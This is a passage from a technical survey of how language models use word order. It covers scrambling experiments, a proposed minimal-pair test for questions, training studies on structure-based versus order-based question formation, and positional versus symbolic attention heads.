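In Chen and colleagues' own figures, shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a point in mathematics but by about 2 to 10 points on code. This contradicts their statement that the loss was less than half a point in every domain. Shuffling words lowered code scores far more than shuffling lines did, and left OLMo with almost no correct programs.

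In mathematics, the reasoning often states the final answer, and a model can find that number even when the words are scrambled. When Chen and colleagues hid every occurrence of the right answer, GPT-OSS's score fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3%, so the order of the lines matters little even when the model has to work out the answer from the remaining steps. But the words within each line stayed in order, so this test doesn't show how much a model relies on word order to tell "you are" from "are you".

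Other studies of reasoning text also find that some disorder does little harm. In *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026), shuffling the sentences hardly affected how well a model's confidence identified the best of several answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on grade-school mathematics with 10% of the tokens in part of the reasoning shuffled. They answered almost as accurately as models trained on clean reasoning, although none of the reasoning they produced passed a formal check. Heavier shuffling made models progressively worse at generalizing.

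*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that models often explain a scrambled fixed expression correctly but fail to put its words back in their exact original order.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured agreement between models from a pool of 16 on which sentences are similar. Agreement was lower for word lists than for normal sentences. Word lists lack grammar as well as normal order, so this result does not isolate the effect of order.

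### Why a high score on scrambled text proves little

If a model still scores high when the words are scrambled, the task did not need word order, but the model may still use word order when it is available and necessary. People can often work out a scrambled sentence too, and they easily tell "are you" from "you are".

In most sentences, the words and their order give the same information. Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that averages over ordinary text therefore hide the cases in which order determines the meaning. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 test items depend on order and each has two possible answers. A model that ignored order would still guess about 20 of them correctly, and missing the rest would lower its overall score by only about 2 percentage points.

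Their tests on subjects and objects avoided this by swapping the two nouns. They also shuffled sentences so that no word moved more than two slots. The probes did little better than chance on nouns in unusual roles in these shuffled sentences, so approximate position was not enough. Telling the running pair apart requires at least as much precision, since each word moves by only one slot.

Ordinary questions are a poor test of whether a model uses word order, because punctuation and wh-words usually identify them as questions. Tests of answering yes/no questions do not help either, because every item is a question and the model never has to recognize one.

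### A minimal-pair test for questions

A direct test would put the running pair after the same earlier text, with matching tokens, and compare the probabilities of a question mark and a full stop as the next token:

$$D = \ln \frac{P(\text{?} \mid \text{are you ready})}{P(\text{.} \mid \text{are you ready})} - \ln \frac{P(\text{?} \mid \text{you are ready})}{P(\text{.} \mid \text{you are ready})}$$

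A model that ignores order gives both sentences the same probabilities, so $D$ is zero. If the probabilities of "?" and "." were 0.30 and 0.10 after the question, and 0.02 and 0.40 after the statement, $D$ would be $\ln 3 + \ln 20$, or about 4.1. Masking the final punctuation would allow the same test on an encoder. None of the scrambling studies above reports such a score.

The test would need many pairs, with different auxiliaries and longer subjects, as in "are the students ready" and "the students are ready". It would also need pairs in which inversion does not make a question. "Rarely are you ready" and "you are rarely ready" contain the same words and end in the same word, but both are statements. If a model also gave the inverted statement a large positive $D$, it would be responding to "are you" wherever it occurs. Varying the length of the text before each sentence would show whether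 the result holds beyond the first few positions, where the causal mask gives its strongest signal.

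## Training experiments on question formation and positional tasks

Scrambling tests measure how much worse a model performs without word order, but they do not identify the rule it follows when the order is intact. Training experiments come closer to identifying that rule. Researchers train a model from scratch on data that fits two rules equally well, then test it on inputs for which the rules give different answers. The best-known task of this kind is turning an English statement into a yes/no question.

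### Two rules for forming a question

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave networks a statement followed by one of two markers. One marker meant that the network should copy the statement, and the other that it should write the matching question. "You are ready" has only one auxiliary, so there is only one to move. The choice matters when a relative clause, such as "who don't fly", describes the subject. The statement "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" has two auxiliaries before its main verb:

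| Rule | Auxiliary moved | Resulting question |
|---|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | "don't" | "don't the newts who fly do see my yak" |
| Move the main-clause auxiliary | "do" | "do the newts who don't fly see my yak" |

The first rule uses word order and moves the leftmost auxiliary, while the second uses sentence structure and moves the auxiliary that follows the whole subject, "the newts who don't fly". Only the second rule produces correct English.

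The training questions came from statements with no relative clause or with one on the object, as in "the newts do see my yak who does fly". The first auxiliary in these statements ("do" in the example) is also the main one, so moving the first auxiliary and moving the main auxiliary produce the same question. A rule that moved the last auxiliary would fail on the example. Statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared in training only with the copy marker, so the networks never saw the questions made from them.

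In the final test, the networks rarely got a whole question right, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word. Most networks began their questions with one of the two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time. A score near 100% therefore means a network moves the main-clause auxiliary, and a score near 0% means it moves the first auxiliary in the statement.

This task tests how a model writes a question when a marker in the input requires one. A model that moves the wrong auxiliary may still easily distinguish "are you ready" from "you are ready".

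### The first results

McCoy and colleagues tested recurrent networks, some with an older form of attention. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember. Location-based attention selects a place in the sentence without comparing the words there, while content-based attention compares them. The table gives the median first-word score over 100 training runs.

| Network | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
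|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 5% | 1% |

Neither kind of attention consistently led networks to the same rule. Location-based attention made GRUs much more likely to follow the structure-based rule, but had the opposite effect on simple recurrent networks. A network that attends by position therefore does not necessarily learn a rule based on order.

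The ability to count words may matter more. The numbers in an LSTM's memory can grow without limit, which makes counting easier, while those in a GRU cannot. Limiting the LSTM's memory raised its score with location-based attention from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. McCoy and colleagues also tested networks on changing the tense of verbs. Only networks that received the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed structure on both tasks.

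In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) ran the question task on small transformers with an encoder and a decoder. On familiar sentence types, the models got at least 95% of whole sentences right on average. On the sentences that separate the rules, their median first-word score was 0.03%, lower than any recurrent network in the comparison, and ten runs with different starting weights gave almost the same result. The transformers also followed order-based rules when changing tense, adding "not" and interpreting words such as "himself". Petty and Frank concluded that large transformers succeed on grammar tests mainly because of their huge training sets rather than their architecture.

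### Longer training and next-token prediction

Later experiments showed that transformers can learn the structure-based rule from the same kind of ambiguous data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training long after accuracy on familiar sentence types had stopped improving, and performance on the new sentences continued to rise. They called this structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, reported first-word scores of roughly 34% with ordinary training and 92% with the longer training.

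Murty and colleagues had also changed what the model learned to predict. Petty and Frank trained their models to produce the question from the statement, so only errors in the question counted in training. Murty and colleagues trained a decoder to predict every token, including those in the statement. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the objective by training transformers on five objectives for the same number of steps.

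The example pair has 21 tokens, with 11 for the statement and its marker and 10 for the question. Language modelling counts errors on all 21, while the earlier method counts only the last 10. With language modelling, the first-word score averaged about 75% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. No run with the other four objectives reached 100% at the standard settings. The closest alternative also read from left to right but ignored errors in the statement, and its best average was 60%, with a 12-layer model. Long training alone is therefore not enough. GRUs also learned the structure-based rule with language modelling but not with the earlier method.

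Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a grammar built from phrases is the simplest way to account for every token in the data, even if moving the first auxiliary is a simpler way to form a question. To test this, they wrote phrase-based and order-based grammars for an easier task, subject-verb agreement, and compared how simply each explained the data. Transformers tended to follow phrase structure when the phrase-based grammar explained the data better. This correlation between grammars and behaviour does not show that training searches for the simplest grammar.

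### Both rules in one network

Most of these studies infer a model's rule from its answers. Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the heads responsible, by switching off some heads and leaving all other weights unchanged. After 15,000 training steps, the full model scored 30% on the new sentences. It scored 100% with one subset of its heads and 0% with another. The second subset still handled the familiar sentences perfectly, as the first-auxiliary rule would.

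A set of heads that applies the order-based rule could first be found after about 6,000 training steps, and one that applies the structure-based rule after about 9,000, when the whole model still scored only 5%. Both sets could be found for most of the remaining training, even as the whole model's answers moved towards the structure-based rule. A model can therefore score poorly while containing a set of heads that already applies the correct rule.

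The selection process used 100 sentences that separate the rules, so it might have created the behaviour it found. This is unlikely because the process failed on networks with random weights and found no order-based selection in models whose training data included 10,000 extra examples that fit only the structure-based rule. In models with one head per layer, it found neither rule on average, although these models scored about 70%. Separate sets of heads are therefore not the only way to reach such a score.

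### Variation between training runs

An average score can also hide differences between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 80 models in each setting with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the starting weights. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Scores for three-layer models clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%.

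An average near 70% can therefore mean that no model applies either rule consistently, or that most models learned one rule and the rest learned the other. Seeds do not always matter this much, since the runs in Petty and Frank's experiment were nearly identical.

The training sentences also affected the outcome. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of statements with a clause inside the subject, such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", where "who don't fly" separates "newts" from its auxiliary "do". The training questions still fitted both rules. When such statements made up 10% of the varied material, some models scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when they made up all of it, some models learned the first-auxiliary rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) had already linked the choice of rule to the training data and found that it was unstable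 across seeds.

### Adding a stack

DuSell and Cotterell instead changed the architecture, replacing attention with a stack in one or two of a small transformer's five layers. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits clauses inside other clauses. The version that worked best keeps track of many possible sentence structures at once, and it learned to use the stack without training on grammatical trees.

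They trained every model by language modelling and stopped soon after it no longer improved on familiar sentence types. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the following outputs:

| Model | First word is the main-clause auxiliary | Whole question follows the structure-based rule | Whole question follows the order-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 64.5% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
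| With one stack layer | 73.2% | 31.8% | 1.8% |
| With two stack layers | 86.2% | 19.1% | 6.7% |

The plain transformer gave most of its probability to the correct first word, but it was over 20 times as likely to complete a question by the wrong rule as by the right one. First-word scores can therefore overstate how well a model has learned the structure-based rule, and nearly all the earlier results rely on them.

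The stack greatly improved results on whole questions, but they varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the model with one stack layer. When changing verb tense, even the best stack model still slightly favoured the order-based rule over the structure-based one.

### Models trained on speech to children

The two rules come from a debate about how children learn language. Children rarely hear questions that distinguish the rules, yet they generally move the main-clause auxiliary. Noam Chomsky argued that children must therefore have an inborn bias towards structure. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and critics dispute how rare such questions are.

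In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) tested the argument on transformers and LSTMs trained to predict the next word in about 8.5 million words of speech to children. For statements such as "the dog who has seen a boy did try", they compared the probabilities a model gave to six possible questions. The question that most often got the highest probability had the form "has the dog who has seen a boy try", but the correct question is "did the dog who has seen a boy try".

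These two differ only in the first word. The last word shows which is correct, because "did" goes with "try" and "has" would need "tried". A model must therefore link two words eight positions apart, which a previous-token head cannot do by itself. In only 27% of cases, the transformers chose a question that moved the main-clause auxiliary and followed structure throughout. This figure includes questions with a second copy of the auxiliary left in place.

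In another experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained models on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions taken from the same kind of speech. The transformers wrote 87% of new, ordinary questions perfectly and got the first word right almost every time. On artificial sentences for which the two rules produce different questions, they moved the first auxiliary more often than the main one. But for some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually began the question with the same word, wherever it stood in the statement. This follows neither rule, and a test with only two possible answers could have missed it.

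Models trained on much more text do better. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) cites earlier work in which the pretrained models T5 and BART followed the structure-based rule after fine-tuning on these transformations, unlike models trained from scratch.

### A test with the same words in both orders

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, compared models trained on different amounts of text. Like the running pair, some of their test pairs contain the same words in two orders. In one pair, "will the man who the boy did see leave" and "did the man who the boy see will leave", both sentences begin like questions, but only the first is grammatical. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical version a higher probability, so chance is 50%.

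The child-like training text mixed speech to children with other conversation, film subtitles and simple writing. In one version, Yang and colleagues removed the sentences that directly support the correct rule. The table also includes a simple statistical model that predicts each word from the four before it:

| Model and training text | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
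|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, child-like text without direct evidence | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | not tested |
| Transformer, child-like text with direct evidence | 55.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| Transformer, Wikipedia | 61.0% | 59.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| Four-word statistical model, child-like text without direct evidence | 60.7% | 56.8% | 56.9% | not tested |

Yang and colleagues take the above-chance scores as a sign that transformers can learn structure from indirect evidence. The last row weakens that conclusion for question formation, because a model that uses only the four previous words scored higher than the transformer trained on the same text. Familiar word combinations could therefore explain such a small advantage over chance. Yang and colleagues also write that child-like text worked better than Wikipedia for question formation, but the transformers trained on Wikipedia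 scored higher at every size.

The transformer's score did not improve with more child-like text or with the direct evidence, which made up only about 0.2% of sentences. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every sentence type in the benchmark. Large models can thus handle the word order these questions need, but it is still unclear how a model could learn it from as little text as a child hears.

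Yang and colleagues also tried to make learning easier. They trained models on nested brackets first, guided attention with grammatical trees, or temporarily lowered the attention scores of distant words. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the structures in their benchmark.

### The number task and the letter task

Question formation involves many grammatical details, which makes individual heads hard to interpret. In their 2026 follow-up on positional and symbolic heads, Urrutia and colleagues used two simpler tasks and a 12-layer RoPE transformer with one head per layer. Each text had 17 tokens, and the model had to make one to four jumps from the last token to find the answer.

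Two shortened examples show the difference:

| Task | Text | Path from the last token | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A B C D 2 4 2 | Two tokens back to the other 2, then two more back to C | C |
| Letter | A1 C2 B4 EC FA GE | From GE to the pair that starts with E, then to the pair that starts with C | C2 |

In the number task, positional heads look back as many tokens as the current number specifies and copy what is there only if it is a letter. In the example, a positional head copies C to the position of the first 2 in one layer. In a later layer, a positional head at the final 2 looks back two tokens and copies the C there. Symbolic heads then preserve the answer until the last layer. The letter task relies entirely on symbolic heads, because each jump requires finding an earlier pair with the matching letter.

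At the start of training, every head spread its attention almost evenly, so all the heads scored high on both the positional and the symbolic measure. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. In the number task, the model learned one jump first, then two, three and four, as more positional heads appeared. In the letter task, it learned all four lengths at nearly the same time, when a symbolic head formed in the last layer. The timing and the attention patterns both support the account that positional heads solve the number task and a symbolic head solves the letter task.

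### Why matching by content extends further

Urrutia and colleagues then added tokens to the start of each text. The answer stayed the same distance from the end, so the model could ignore the added tokens. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length, but on the number task the model barely generalized to longer texts.

Their explanation extends the hand-built previous-token head from the section on position codes to one that looks back $m$ tokens. With a single rotation speed $\theta$, its score at distance $d$ is

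$$s(d) = \cos\big((d - m)\,\theta\big)$$

As before, a wrong distance can score almost as high as the right one. In a text of $n$ tokens, the gap between the highest score and the next is at most

$$\Delta_{\text{number}}(n) \le \min\left(1 - \cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right)$$

The second limit comes from dividing the circle into $n$ equal arcs. The distances from 0 to $n$ give $n + 1$ angles, so at least two must fall in the same arc. After a number of steps equal to the difference between those two distances, the rotation is almost back at its starting point, so a token that far from the right one gets nearly the same score.

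A symbolic head can instead give each letter its own direction. With eight letters spaced evenly around the circle, neighbouring letters are $\omega = 2\pi/8$ radians apart. Rotation now only gets in the way, so the head does best with a very slow speed, and the gap is at most

$$\Delta_{\text{letter}}(n) \le 1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$$

Using speeds taken from the trained models, 0.8 radians per token for the number task and 0.0027 for the letter task, the limits are:

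| Length of text | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 100 tokens | 0.002 | 0.13 |

Without rotation, the letter head's limit would stay at 0.29 for any length. Both kinds of head also have a second problem, which is that softmax spreads attention over more tokens as a text grows.

These formulas describe heads with one rotation speed, but trained heads have many. A second speed can distinguish distances that the first cannot, as in the earlier example of a previous-token head. The letter head's limit falls to zero at about 290 tokens, yet the trained model still worked at 850. The theory is therefore better at explaining which task should extend further than at predicting the length at which a model fails.

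Large language models showed a similar difference on one-jump versions of the tasks. Urrutia and colleagues tested GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without extended reasoning:

| Length of text | Number task, all three models | Letter task, all three models |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | below 50% | above 88% |
| 100 tokens | below 10% | above 65% |

This test measured only the models' answers, so it does not show that positional heads caused the errors. It also provides little evidence about "are you", which requires looking back only one token. Language models get constant practice at that in texts of many lengths, while the number task requires attending across larger, varying distances.

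### Order-based rules and positional heads

The difference between the first-auxiliary rule and the structure-based rule does not correspond to the difference between positional and symbolic heads. To find the first auxiliary, a model must recognize auxiliaries by their content before it compares their positions. Finding the main-clause auxiliary also requires word order, which shows where the subject and its relative clause end. In the letter task, symbolic heads match letters without grouping them into phrases.

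Ahuja and colleagues came closest to connecting the two lines of research by finding heads that produce each rule, but they did not test whether those heads respond to position or content. Applying Urrutia and colleagues' block-swap scores to both sets of heads could test this. If the order-based heads were no more positional than the others, the difference between the rules would have to come from what the heads copy or how later layers combine it.
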